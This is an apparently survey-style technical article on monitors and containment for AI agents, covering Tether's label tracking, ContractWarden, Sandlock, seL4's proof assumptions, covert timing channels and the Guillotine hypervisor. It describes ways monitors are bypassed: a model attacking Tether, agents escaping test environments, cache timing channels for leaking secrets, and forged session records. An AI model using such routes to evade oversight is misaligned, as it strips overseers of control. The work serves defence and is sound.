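The monitor has to determine what each command copies in order to update the labels. A plain copy command names its source and destination, but a command that runs a Python script names only the script. Which files the script opens may depend on its input or on the contents of other files, and no analyser can work this out for every program. Running the command would reveal its effects, but by then it might have deleted a file or sent data away.

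### A trial run

Tether, Google DeepMind's monitor for such agents, runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and keeps the changes only if they obey the rule set:

1. Tether places an overlay on the file system. The command reads the real files through it, but all changes go into the overlay.
2. A tracing tool records the system calls that the command makes.
3. All outgoing network traffic goes to a proxy, a relay program on the same machine, which holds each request and records its destination.
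4. An inference program turns these records into a list of abstract actions, such as "copy this file to that one".
5. The monitor checks each action against the rule set and the current labels, and updates the labels if it allows the action.
6. If the monitor allows every action, Tether copies the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards them.

The overlay works for files because a command that changes a file can read the change back. It can't work for network requests because only the real server can reply. The monitor therefore checks each request while the command waits, using the actions inferred so far, and the proxy forwards or drops it. If the command breaks a rule later, Tether can still discard the file changes but can't recall requests already forwarded.

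### From system calls to abstract actions

System calls show that a process read one file and wrote another, but not whether the written data came from the file it read. The inference program therefore records every file a process has read and treats anything the process writes afterwards as derived from all of them. It also passes this list of files on to any process that receives the output.

The monitor's state has three parts: T, the label of the agent's working memory; P, the agent's privilege level (user or administrator); and σ, which gives the label of each file and network address. The table shows six of the eleven abstract actions. The other five cover creating and deleting files, receiving and downloading network data, and gaining administrator rights.

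| What a process did | Inferred action | Change to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file and displayed output to the agent | *read* | T becomes the join of T and the file's label |
| Wrote to a file, having read none | *write* | The file's label becomes its join with T |
| Read one file and wrote another | *copy* | The new file gets the old one's label, joined with one for its folder |
| Read several files and wrote another | *concatenate* | The new file gets the join of all their labels, joined with one for its folder |
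| Read a file and sent a network request | *uploadNet* | None; the rules check T and the file's label |
| Sent a request, having read no file | *sendNet* | None; the rules check T |

In the inventory example, the copy changes the report's label from Public to Sensitive. The monitor therefore blocks the second upload, although both uploads produce the same *uploadNet* action.

### Proofs for the rules, tests for the inference

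People write Tether's rules in a small language inside the proof assistant Lean, which runs that same text as the monitor. The theorems are therefore about the rules that actually run, although Lean's compiler and runtime still have to work correctly.

Four theorems hold for every rule set in this language:

- Adding a rule that allows an action never cancels another rule's refusal.
- If a developer marks one rule set as required by another, nothing in the other can override its refusals.
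- The order of the rules makes no difference.
- A refused action changes no label and grants no privilege.

Seven more theorems concern the 24 rules that Sistla and colleagues used in their evaluation. These rules rank data as Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, and separately as trusted or untrusted. One states that if the agent's memory starts without Secret data, it never acquires any. The proof goes through the actions one at a time. Only reading a file or receiving a network reply can raise T, and the rules block both if the data is Secret. Every permitted action therefore joins T with a label no higher than Sensitive, so T never rises above Sensitive.

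Other theorems state that Secret data is never sent to an outside host, that protected system files stay unchanged apart from listed exceptions, and that an agent which has seen sensitive or untrusted data cannot gain administrator rights. All seven theorems hold for action sequences of any length. A language model helped write the proofs, and Lean checked them.

These theorems take the abstract actions as given, and Sistla and colleagues have not proved that the inference program produces them correctly. If the program missed a copy, the new file's label would stay too low, and the monitor would allow an upload that it should refuse. They tested the program by fuzzing, which means running it on many randomly generated cases. Their fuzzer generates a chain of file operations whose correct labels are known, carries them out with randomly chosen commands, and compares Tether's decision and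 final labels with the correct ones.

They also had a language model try to get past the monitor on ten tasks, using only the kinds of action that Tether models. The language model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as they repaired the gaps it found.

The trusted base therefore includes the inference program, the Linux kernel, the tracer, the overlay, the proxy and Lean. This is much more than Moon and Varshney need to trust for typed actions, where the framework receives each action in a form that already specifies its effect.

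### Results on recorded runs

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest (system-administration tasks) and LinuxArena (software-engineering tasks). The agent did only its main task in the honest runs, but also pursued a harmful side task in the harmful ones.

Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a language model reviews actions before they happen. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision. The researchers ran the reviewer with its default instructions and again with Tether's rules added.

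| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: harmful runs blocked | MonitoringBenchHonest: honest runs blocked | LinuxArena: harmful runs blocked | LinuxArena: honest runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Reviewer, default | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| Reviewer with Tether's rules | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

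Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs, while the reviewer blocked 91.6% by default and 89.2% with Tether's rules added. Most of the difference comes from MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena, the reviewer with Tether's rules missed two harmful runs and blocked a third as many honest runs as Tether did. But the reviewer's verdict on the same run could change between attempts, while Tether always makes the same decision for the same actions and labels.

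Anthropic reports a much lower false-positive rate for auto mode, 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, but this counts single actions rather than whole runs. If errors were independent, a run of 25 actions would have a 9.5% chance of at least one false block. That is close to the 9.7% of honest runs that the default reviewer blocked in the Tether comparison, although the tasks and model versions differed. Anthropic also found that the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Tether's rules can't account for a user's agreement unless someone has turned it into labels and lists beforehand.

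Tether's perfect score applies to a selected group of runs. Sistla and colleagues left out runs they could not replay from start to finish, then kept only those in which every action ran in the foreground and belonged to a type Tether models. Even with a random sample, 344 successes in 344 attempts would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.9%, at 95% confidence.

The team also refined the rules on the benchmarks. A language model proposed rules and the team tried them on recorded runs, repeating this until the rules satisfied the seven theorems without blocking too much honest work. The evaluation used the same benchmarks, so new tasks could well produce more errors of both kinds. However, the team set each task's labels and permitted hosts from the description of its main task, without using the harmful side task.

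Sistla and colleagues also analysed replayable runs outside this selection. Of these, 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena required someone to judge content, for example whether an edit to a permitted source file was malicious. Tether could stop another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, with stricter rules that forbid background programs and database connections, but those rules would also stop honest agents from using either.

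### Labels inside the Linux kernel

Another way to track what a shell command does is to put the labels in the kernel, which already handles every file access. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this with small programs that Linux checks and then runs inside its kernel.

Before a task starts, a language model may suggest a setting for each file or folder on a list. The setting is *allow*, *deny* or *no_egress*. Under *no_egress*, a process can read the file but then loses network access. A person has to confirm every setting. The task's first process waits while a privileged program installs and checks the settings, and it never starts if anything goes wrong.

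Each process and file carries a pair ⟨L, E⟩. L has 64 bits, one for each task that might have influenced it, and E is a single bit that forbids network use. Two pairs combine by the rule

⟨L₁, E₁⟩ ⊔ ⟨L₂, E₂⟩ = ⟨L₁ ∨ L₂, E₁ ∨ E₂⟩,

where ∨ gives 1 if either bit is 1. A new process inherits its parent's pair. Reading a file adds the file's pair to the process, and opening a file for writing adds the process's pair to the file. The task cannot change a 1 back to 0.

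Suppose the inventory has the setting *no_egress*. When the agent copies it into the report, the copying process gets E = 1 and passes this to the report. The program that later tries to upload the report gets E = 1 by reading it, so the kernel refuses to let it send. The kernel allows the upload that comes before the copy, so ContractWarden makes the same decisions here as Tether, without a trial run.

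Its labels are coarser, though. E forbids every outside destination because ContractWarden has no list of permitted hosts. If the agent's own process belongs to the task and reads the inventory, it also loses network access and can't use a model that runs on a provider's computer.

Cui and colleagues tested ContractWarden on 19 security properties, 30 times each, and all 570 runs gave the required result. They derived the properties from their own design goals and used test programs rather than agents, so the results don't show how often ContractWarden would block legitimate work.

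Under ContractWarden, programs that did little but open and read files took 12–13% longer in a virtual machine and 36–62% longer on a physical one. The percentages are high partly because these operations are fast. In a separate test, ContractWarden added about a quarter of a microsecond to opening, reading and closing a file. The closest earlier system, *ActPlane* (2026), offers a richer rule language and spreads labels between processes, files and network connections. Under ActPlane, the same programs took 33–61% longer in the virtual machine and 137–179% longer on the physical one.

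The trusted base consists of the Linux kernel, the privileged program that installs the settings, and the person who confirms them. Nobody has proved the kernel or the program correct, and a file missing from the list has no protection.

People can be a weak part of such a system. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each tester received one clearly dangerous request among ordinary ones, and only 13.6% refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. But the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests that people stop reading. ContractWarden asks only once for each listed file or folder, before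 the task begins, so it should cause less fatigue. Cui and colleagues have not yet tested whether people choose the right settings.

### Confinement without administrator rights

Both Tether and ContractWarden follow data from file to file. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a simpler tool that only limits what each command can reach. A developer can use it on an ordinary Linux machine without administrator rights.

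Sandlock enforces each rule at the earliest point where the rule can be checked reliably. The kernel enforces rules with fixed answers, such as which folders a command may read. Sandlock sets these rules through Landlock and seccomp, two Linux features that let a process give up rights before it runs untrusted code. Other rules depend on something known only while the command runs, such as the address of a server. For these, the kernel pauses the system call and hands the decision to a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the address, checks it and makes the connection itself, so the address it checked is also the one it uses. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can check a rule reliably, Sandlock blocks the operation.

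A developer can also tighten the rules during a run, for example by withdrawing network access when the agent moves from installing packages to running tests. The program's name can signal this change, but Wang and Zheng don't treat names as a security boundary, because a name doesn't determine what a program does. Like Tether, Sandlock can store file changes separately and then keep or discard them, but it does not hold back network requests in this way.

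Sandlock has no labels, so a sandbox that may read scratch/report.txt and contact api.github.com can make both uploads in the inventory example. The developer has to divide the work into stages with different rights. For example, one stage can read the inventory but has no network access, and another has network access but cannot read the inventory or any file made from it. The kernel keeps the stages apart, much as CaMeL separates its two models. But Sandlock doesn't check what one stage passes to the next, or whether the developer divided the work sensibly.

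Wang and Zheng ran only ten checks, all of which gave the expected result. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the time it took to start a command. Docker, a common tool for isolating programs, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to start one. A database ran at its normal speed under Sandlock. A network exchange that the supervisor had to handle took 55 microseconds instead of 20, a negligible delay compared with the time a language model call takes.

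| System | How it decides | Cost | Trusted base, besides hardware and rule set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether, by Sistla and colleagues | Labels, updated from a traced trial run | Tracing slowed the experiments considerably | Linux kernel, tracer, overlay, proxy, inference program, Lean |
| ContractWarden, by Cui and colleagues | Labels that the kernel updates at each file access | 12–62% on file-heavy tests | Linux kernel, the installing program, the person who confirms the settings |
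| Sandlock, by Wang and Zheng | Fixed rights for each command or stage | About 5 milliseconds per start | Linux kernel, supervisor, the agent program that starts the sandbox |

All three depend on the whole Linux kernel. Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine instead of Sandlock when hostile programs from different customers share a computer.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Both Tether and ContractWarden are designed to overestimate how far data has spread. Suppose a program reads 200 public files and one sensitive file, then writes 200 new files, only one of which contains sensitive data. The system calls don't show which one, so Tether labels all 200 as Sensitive to avoid missing it, and blocks uploads of any of them to outside sites.

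This explains some of Tether's errors. It blocked 74 honest runs, 17 of them because the agent had read sensitive or secret files, for instance while searching every file on the machine, even though it might never have used their contents. In 50 others, the agent edited a protected file that it had not been asked to change, and in the remaining 7 it contacted a host that was not declared in the task. Sistla and colleagues regard these 57 refusals as correct applications of the rules.

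False positives become a bigger problem when harmful runs are rare. Let p be the share of runs that are harmful, r the share of harmful runs that the monitor blocks, and f the share of honest runs that it blocks by mistake. The share of blocked runs that are really harmful is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 runs, 10 of them harmful, and the monitor blocks every harmful run and 5% of the honest ones. It then blocks 10 harmful runs and about 500 honest ones, so only about 2% of the blocked runs are harmful. In the Tether evaluation, 344 of the 418 blocked runs (82%) were harmful, because a much larger share of the benchmark runs were harmful.

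Better detection cannot help, since r is already 1. For half of the blocked runs to be harmful, f would have to fall to about 0.1%. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* also concluded that the false-alarm rate limits the performance of systems that look for break-ins. If only Tether's 17 errors from reading files counted, f would be 1.1%, and about 8.5% of blocked runs would be harmful.

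The harm from a false block depends on whether the agent can find another way to do its task. Anthropic reports that in auto mode the agent receives the reason for the refusal and usually finds one, so a mistake leads to one retry. If the agent cannot find another way, the 500 honest runs in the example fail.

Sistla and colleagues suggest that some refusals could become questions to the user. In the example, people would then have to answer about 510 questions to find 10 harmful runs. If they did no better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, they would stop one or two of the ten, although the monitor had caught them all. They might do better with a different kind of question. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to run a single command, but 39% of the plans that the agent asks them to approve.

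## What can make a proved boundary fail?

A proof about a monitor covers only the actions that reach the monitor, and an agent may have other ways to affect the world. Some exist before the agent starts, such as a browser that an employee left logged in to a bank's site. Others appear while it works. Suppose an agent is allowed to write to a shared folder, and every night a program with broader permissions acts on the files there. The monitor correctly allows the write, but hours later the program acts on the file and causes damage, and the monitor doesn't check that program.

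The item being checked can also change between the check and the action. If another program replaces a file just after the monitor approves it, the agent gets a file that nobody checked. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an operating system that checks agents' tool calls in its kernel. The system prevents this problem when an agent does one thing at a time, but not when several things happen at once.

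A monitor can also crash or become unreachable. If the agent's program carries on without it, every crash removes the boundary. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) describes a monitor from the authors' own company that is designed to fail closed. An action goes ahead only if the monitor returns a valid, signed approval, and the agent doesn't start if it can't reach the monitor. Automatic tools proved this property for a model of the monitor and for the code that makes its decisions.

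Those proofs apply only once a request has arrived. To check complete mediation, meaning that every action passes through the required checkpoints, Dobrin and Chmiel compare each installation with a list of those checkpoints and search for actions that skipped one. This evidence is useful but weaker than the proof about the decisions.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents under evaluation had reached other organisations' systems from test environments meant to contain them.

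### Where the monitor runs

A monitor inside the agent's own process receives the most information, including each tool's name, its arguments and the conversation that led to the call. But code that the agent runs in that process can alter or skip the monitor. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that such monitors can inspect the arguments of a tool call but don't control the system calls that the tool makes once it is running.

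When the monitor runs in a separate process, it has its own memory, which the kernel protects. But it receives only what the agent's program sends, so something else must remove the agent's other routes to files and networks.

A monitor in the kernel receives the system calls of every program on the machine, including programs that a tool starts, but it has much less information about what those calls mean. Zou and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a file whose contents come from a poisoned memory entry. The kernel can't distinguish this from an ordinary write. A hypervisor receives even less information, mainly disk block requests and network packets, and the packets are often encrypted.

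| Place of the monitor | What it receives | What must work, besides the monitor and the processor |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's process | Tool calls, their arguments and the conversation | All the code in that process, and the kernel |
| A separate process | Requests that the agent's program sends | The kernel, and the settings that close other routes |
| The kernel | System calls from every program | The whole kernel |
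| A hypervisor | Requests from the guest system to its devices | The hypervisor, but not the guest's kernel |
| Separate hardware | Data that crosses the connection | The connection, and the absence of any other |

Moving the monitor down the table makes it harder to bypass but leaves it with less information to judge an action by. Putting a separate monitor above a kernel or hypervisor avoids this trade-off. The kernel or hypervisor blocks routes around the monitor, which doesn't require interpreting the actions, so the monitor only has to check the actions that reach it.

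Son instead puts the detailed checks in the kernel, which accounts for about 194,000 of the system's roughly 286,000 lines of code. Heiser's rule of one to three bugs per thousand lines implies about 200 to 600 bugs in the kernel. That estimate may be too high, because the code is in Rust, which prevents many memory errors.

One of Son's checks also uses a language model to judge whether a call is dangerous. In a test on 101 tool calls, removing this check lowered the F1 score from 0.789 to 0.357. An F1 score of 1 means that the checker missed no dangerous calls and raised no false alarms. Most of the system's ability to recognise dangerous calls therefore comes from a learned component, which is part of the trusted base.

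### What audits of agent systems found

*Ring-0 by Default* checks current agents for equivalents of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 of the mechanisms have an equivalent with comparable protection, and 65 are missing. Most of the missing ones are protections, such as separate privilege levels, resource limits, and a log that the audited program cannot change.

The paper also reports experiments that covered 25 of the mechanisms, using three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI). In 16 cases the results matched the analysis, in 7 they made it more precise, and in 2 they showed some protection where the analysis had found none. When resuming a session, all three agents accepted a forged record as a genuine message from the user. Stopping a task could leave its process running. Subagents inherited all the permissions of the agent that started them.

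The forged record is a failure of tamper-proofing under Anderson's requirements, and the checks that an agent can avoid by using a different tool are a failure of complete mediation. Rules written in the prompt meet none of the three requirements. The experiments tested whether each boundary holds, so they don't show how often real attacks succeed. A sandbox around the whole agent would limit the damage from these weaknesses but not remove them.

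Son's audit counts the paths from programs to resources in a single system. The system's agents run in a sandbox that offers them 18 functions. Fifteen of these pass through the monitor, and the other three only read data. All 20 registered tools also pass through the monitor. Programs outside the sandbox can use 21 system calls. Eight of these are checked by design, seven don't touch any resource that the rules protect, and six touch a protected resource but have no check yet.

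Son classifies 53 of the 59 paths as either checked or harmless. The proportion matters less than who can reach the other six. The sandboxed agents cannot make system calls, so they could use those six only if they escaped or got another program to act for them. An earlier version of the paper counted 123 paths and claimed that all were mediated, but Son withdrew that claim after redoing the count. Even testing every listed path cannot reveal a path missing from the list.

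A boundary may also be called verified without having been proved. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents a small monitor that records every action an agent takes, and at one point calls it a verified kernel. But the paper assumes that the monitor's code is correct and leaves machine-checked verification to future work. Its guarantee also does not hold against anyone with administrator rights on the computer, who could stop the monitor and rewrite its records.

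### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4's developers publish the assumptions behind its proofs. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts below. The right-hand column gives an example of what an error in each could do.

| What the proofs assume to be correct | Possible effect of an error |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel | A program resumes with another program's data in a register |
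| About 1,200 lines of boot code | The kernel starts in a state that the proofs exclude |
| The hardware | A fault changes a page table |
| Control of caches and stored address translations | A program keeps using memory after losing its right to it |
| A set of conditions on how the kernel uses its own memory | The kernel reads or writes a different location from the one in the proof |
| Devices that access memory directly | A device overwrites the kernel |
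| No channels outside the model (confidentiality only) | A secret leaks through timing |

The assembly and boot code total about 1,540 lines. By the same rule of thumb, that much ordinary code would contain two to five bugs, although the developers have reviewed these lines thoroughly by hand. A different kind of risk is that the developers' list of conditions on the kernel's memory use may be incomplete. They proved that the kernel meets every condition on the list, but no tool checked whether any are missing.

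A monitor on top of seL4 also depends on what the kernel's specification guarantees to programs. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains that researchers verify programs on seL4 by assuming statements of the form "if this is true before the system call, that is true afterwards". They took these statements from the reference manual's English description of the kernel's behaviour. The kernel's code has been proved to follow its formal specification, but nobody had proved that the specification implies these statements.

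The hardest cases are calls that wait. When a monitor requests its next message and none has arrived, the kernel suspends it until another program sends one. Any number of unrelated calls and interrupts may happen in between, and the proof has to show that none of them changes anything the monitor relies on. Sison reports that proofs for some important cases are almost complete. Until they are finished, the separate proofs of the monitor and the kernel, though valid, don't amount to a proof of the combined system.

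### Devices and accelerators

A network card usually copies incoming data into memory itself, without going through the processor, which is called direct memory access (DMA). Page tables restrict the processor's accesses but not necessarily a device's, so a driver that gives a card the wrong address can make it overwrite the monitor or the kernel. An error in an seL4 driver cannot break the kernel's security unless the device uses DMA. In that case, seL4's developers state that the driver must also be verified for the proof to hold.

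Many computers have an IOMMU, a unit that applies page tables to devices as well. It can confine a device to its own part of memory, but only if the unit and the code that sets it up work correctly.

Large language models run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic that neural networks need. Accelerators use DMA heavily, and their drivers are so large and complex that verifying one would be far harder than verifying LionsOS's 569-line network driver. If an accelerator is in the same computer as the monitor, the assumption about devices is the most doubtful in the table. The assumption about hidden channels is also important if several users share the accelerator. The risk from the assembly and boot code is the same as on any other computer.

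A designer can avoid much of this by using two computers. One holds the accelerator and runs the model. The other runs the monitor, holds the keys and files, and receives the model's proposed actions as text over a cable. An error in the accelerator's driver cannot change the monitor's memory. The driver and the accelerator can stay out of the trusted base if the model's computer has no other connection to anything the rules protect. Agents that use a model on a provider's computer already have part of this separation, but the provider's computer has many other connections.

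Some accelerators have their own security features, such as secure boot, which lets a chip start only approved software, and confidential computing, which hides a program's data from the rest of the computer. Some versions are already common. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine such features as a way for states to check how others use AI chips. They find unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, such as suppliers that one side does not trust.

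They also consider separate devices that intercept the data passing between chips. Engineers could add these to existing chips, even insecure ones, but would first have to solve several design problems, including how to tell from the intercepted data what the chips were computing. The opponent in this work is a state that wants to hide something, so the requirements are stricter than for containing an agent whose operators cooperate.

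### The confinement problem

In 1973, Butler Lampson described what he called the confinement problem. A customer gives private data to a program that someone else wrote and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data on. Even if its files and messages are blocked, the program could signal to an accomplice by varying something not meant for communication, such as how busy it keeps the computer. Lampson called such routes covert channels.

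Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, divide covert channels into storage channels and timing channels. In a storage channel, one program changes stored state that another can observe, for example by filling up a shared table. In a timing channel, the receiver has to measure how long something takes. *Time Protection* notes that storage channels can in principle be eliminated, and seL4's confidentiality proof rules them out for all the state that the kernel handles, but it doesn't cover timing.

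Suppose an agent has read a password, and a second program on the same processor can use the network. No capability connects them, but they share a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. If the agent uses a lot of memory, it pushes the second program's data out of the cache, and the second program runs more slowly in its next turn. If the agent uses little, the second program runs at full speed. Each of the agent's turns can therefore send one bit. With alternating turns of 10 milliseconds, that is at most 50 bits per second. At that rate, sending a password of 16 eight-bit characters would take less than three seconds.

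Real measurements contain noise, so this channel would be slower in practice. It also requires an agent that can run its own programs and a second program that cooperates or that an attacker controls. An agent that only chooses typed actions has much less influence on the cache. A timing channel can only move information, so it cannot break a rule such as the 500-euro spending cap. For this reason, seL4's assumption about hidden channels applies only to the confidentiality theorem.

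Monitors can open timing channels of their own. Son's monitor doesn't hide how long its checks take. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that the pattern of approvals and refusals could reveal information. An agent with permission to send messages could also encode a secret in their timing. No change to the cache would prevent this.

### How time protection works

Ge and colleagues argue that an operating system should control timing channels as it already controls memory. They call this time protection and built it in an experimental version of seL4. For all hidden processor state that one program can change and another can detect, the kernel must either give each program a separate part or reset the state before another program runs.

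Separate parts suit the larger caches. Each page of memory can occupy only certain places in such a cache. Pages that compete for the same places have the same colour, and the kernel gives each domain its own colours. The number of colours is

cache size / (ways × page size),

where the number of ways is how many pieces of data can share one place. A cache of 1,048,576 bytes with 16 ways and pages of 4,096 bytes has 16 colours. A domain with four of them can use a quarter of the cache, but also only a quarter of the memory, even if it needs a great deal of one and little of the other.

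The smallest caches and similar units are too small to divide, so the kernel has to flush them, which means resetting them to a fixed state. A flush takes longer when there is more to write back. Suppose it takes between 20 and 100 microseconds, depending on what the agent did. The next program could then learn something about the agent's activity from when it starts. To prevent this, the kernel always waits until 100 microseconds have passed, which is called padding.

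Padding works only if the kernel pads to the longest possible delay. If the switch sometimes took 130 microseconds, the next program would occasionally start late, and the agent might be able to cause this. Padding therefore depends on the worst-case time bounds that Heiser's group has been re-establishing for seL4. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, 2026) presents this work.

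Closing timing channels also requires hardware support. Sison reports that the x86 and Arm processors tested in the original research had no instructions for flushing many of these units. In some cases the kernel could not switch the unit off either, so it could not close some timing channels. On x86, clearing the smallest data cache meant clearing every cache, which is very slow. Sison's group and ETH Zürich now have an open RISC-V design, Cheshire, with the missing features. One instruction flushes all the small units and waits for a fixed time, and the kernel can divide the large cache into parts of different sizes and flush each one separately.

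### How far the proof has come

In *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, Heiser and Klein (2019) claimed they would be able to prove the absence of these leaks on any hardware that provides the necessary features. In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) set out to reuse seL4's confidentiality proofs, which already assume that each domain runs in fixed time slots. The main addition is a proof that the kernel, while working for one domain, touches only memory addresses that belong to that domain. Otherwise the kernel's accesses would leave traces in another domain's part of the cache.

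The original plan was to add a record of touched addresses to seL4's specification. But many existing proofs rely on certain operations changing nothing, and once the record was added, even reading memory changed it. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, counts more than 685 places where the proofs still broke after the team had repaired others. The C code also touches addresses that are not in the specification.

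Under the new plan, the team avoids the record by fixing the set of permitted addresses in advance and proving the invariant that no reference the kernel holds for a domain points outside that domain's set. Nair began this work in a 2025 thesis, *Updating L4v invariants to aid time protection proofs*. The project targets 64-bit RISC-V, and the table shows its state as of the seL4 summit in September 2026.

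| Task | State |
|---|---|
| Define time protection as a formal property | Published in 2023 |
| Prove it for seL4's specification | In progress |
| Extend the proof to the C code | In progress |
| Let domains communicate without leaking through timing | In development |
| Prove that this communication is safe | Planned |

Communication is difficult because even reading shared memory can leak information. Suppose a program may pass documents to an agent through shared memory but must learn nothing from the agent. When the agent reads a document, it changes what is in the cache, and the program can detect the change when it next uses that memory. Copying the data between separate memory areas avoids this leak but adds roughly 19–34% overhead per page. The team is now developing a version that uses Cheshire's selective flush.

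As of late 2026, time protection has an implementation, measurements and a partial proof, and the best hardware for it is a research design. Anyone who needs to keep a secret from an agent's possible accomplices can avoid most of the problem by running the agent and those accomplices on different computers.

### Bugs in verified systems

In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues published a study of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with correctness proofs. A distributed system is a group of computers that work together, for example to keep copies of the same data. The abstract, which Jones (2017) posted as *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reports 16 bugs. Some crashed servers, some gave users wrong results, and some invalidated the guarantees the proofs were supposed to provide.

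All of the bugs were at the boundary between proved and unproved parts. Faria (2017), replying under the same title, quotes the paper's list of where they were found, which consists of the specification, the auxiliary tools such as the scripts that run the verifier, and the shim layer. A shim is the unproved code that connects a proved program to the network and the disk. The researchers also spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none.

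The study strongly supports proofs but also shows what they leave out. A specification may guarantee too little. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of MIT lecture notes, describes one that may not ensure that the system carries out each request at most once. If a payment service had such a specification, a customer who repeated a request after a lost reply could pay twice, and the proof would still be valid.

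A monitor for an agent has the same weak points. Its shim is the parser that turns the model's text into actions, together with the code that carries out approved actions. PocketFlow's theorem had an error in its specification, which counted a path as safe if it began with the right text. The register leak that seL4's developers fixed in July 2026 involved hardware state that the proofs leave to unproved code.

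A program can have bugs even if the design it implements has been proved correct. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* discusses bugs in programs based on Raft, a popular protocol with a formal specification. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the distinction between a design and its implementations is sound. The specification covers the core of the protocol, and programmers have to fill in the rest based on their own assumptions.

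Testing the boundary can find such errors. When Dobrin and Chmiel's company rewrote its monitor in Rust, the new version gave exactly the same output as the old one on 1,000 prepared cases. A daily comparison with the running system then found nine differences that an earlier check had missed.

### Guillotine

Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *Guillotine*, propose a hypervisor for AI models that might try to escape. The main idea is for the model and the hypervisor to share as little hardware as possible. Each runs on its own dedicated processor cores, and the model's cores have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory or caches, so many side channels between the two cannot exist.

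The model's cores also have no direct access to devices, including accelerators. To use one, the model's program writes a request to a small area of shared memory and signals a hypervisor core. The hypervisor examines the request, operates the device itself and returns the result. It can also pause the model's cores, read and change their memory, and prevent them from creating new machine code.

Physical controls back up the software. Six levels of isolation range from normal operation, through disconnecting the cables, to destroying the hardware. Seven administrators control the level. At least five must agree to relax the isolation, but three can tighten it. If an agent deceived four of them, those four could not relax the isolation, and the other three could still tighten it. However, three mistaken or dishonest administrators can shut the system down.

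Guillotine is a design, and the paper reports no chip, prototype or measurements. Sending every accelerator request through another core would add an unknown delay. Mickens and colleagues recommend proving the hypervisor correct and cite seL4 and mC2 as evidence that this is possible, but those proofs are for other hardware. The trusted base also includes a detector of bad behaviour, which the design treats as a black box. If the detector misses an attack, the cores stay separated, but nothing triggers the stronger levels unless an administrator notices.

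### Proofs above unproved layers

A proof about one layer holds only as far as the layers beneath it do. Suppose there is a chance a that the monitor has a serious error and a chance b that the kernel has one, and that the two are independent. The boundary needs both to work, so the chance that it fails is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

With a = 1% and b = 5%, this is 5.95%. Proving the monitor correct reduces a to zero, but the boundary still has a 5% chance of failing. Replacing the kernel with one that has a 1% chance of a serious error would reduce the total to 1.99% without any proof about the monitor. These percentages are invented, but whatever the real ones are, the weakest layer limits what a proof about another layer can achieve.

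The usual reply is that systems can also have layers that don't depend on each other. Suppose the first boundary has a 5% chance of failing, and so does a second computer that forwards only approved payments. A forbidden payment then requires both to fail, which has a 0.25% chance if the failures are independent. Separation also limits the damage when a layer fails. An agent that takes over its own computer still cannot make payments if the payment key is on the second computer.

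Multiplying the boundaries' failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Two sandboxes on the same kernel share all of that kernel's errors, so the second adds little protection against them. Two computers with the same operating system may have the same flaw. An agent that looks for weaknesses also makes failures less independent, because the skill that gets it through one boundary may help it through the next.

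## Which harms pass through a boundary that works?

An agent can do harm even if a monitor applies its rules correctly and the agent cannot bypass it. The rules may permit a harmful action, the content of a permitted output may cause harm, or many actions that are harmless individually may cause harm together.

### A rule that permits the wrong thing

A company uses an agent to free disk space by deleting old backups. The rules allow it to delete any backup more than 30 days old. The program that makes the backups broke six weeks ago and nobody noticed, so every remaining backup is past the 30-day limit. The agent deletes them all, and the monitor correctly approves each deletion.

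Whoever wrote the rule wanted the company always to have a usable backup, but wrote a rule about the age of backups. A better rule would let the agent delete a backup only if at least three newer ones remain. This is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by counting backups. The rule would still fail if the three newest backups were corrupt. Its writer might add a test that restores each one, but someone has to think of each such failure before the rule can cover it.

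### Harm in the meaning of an output

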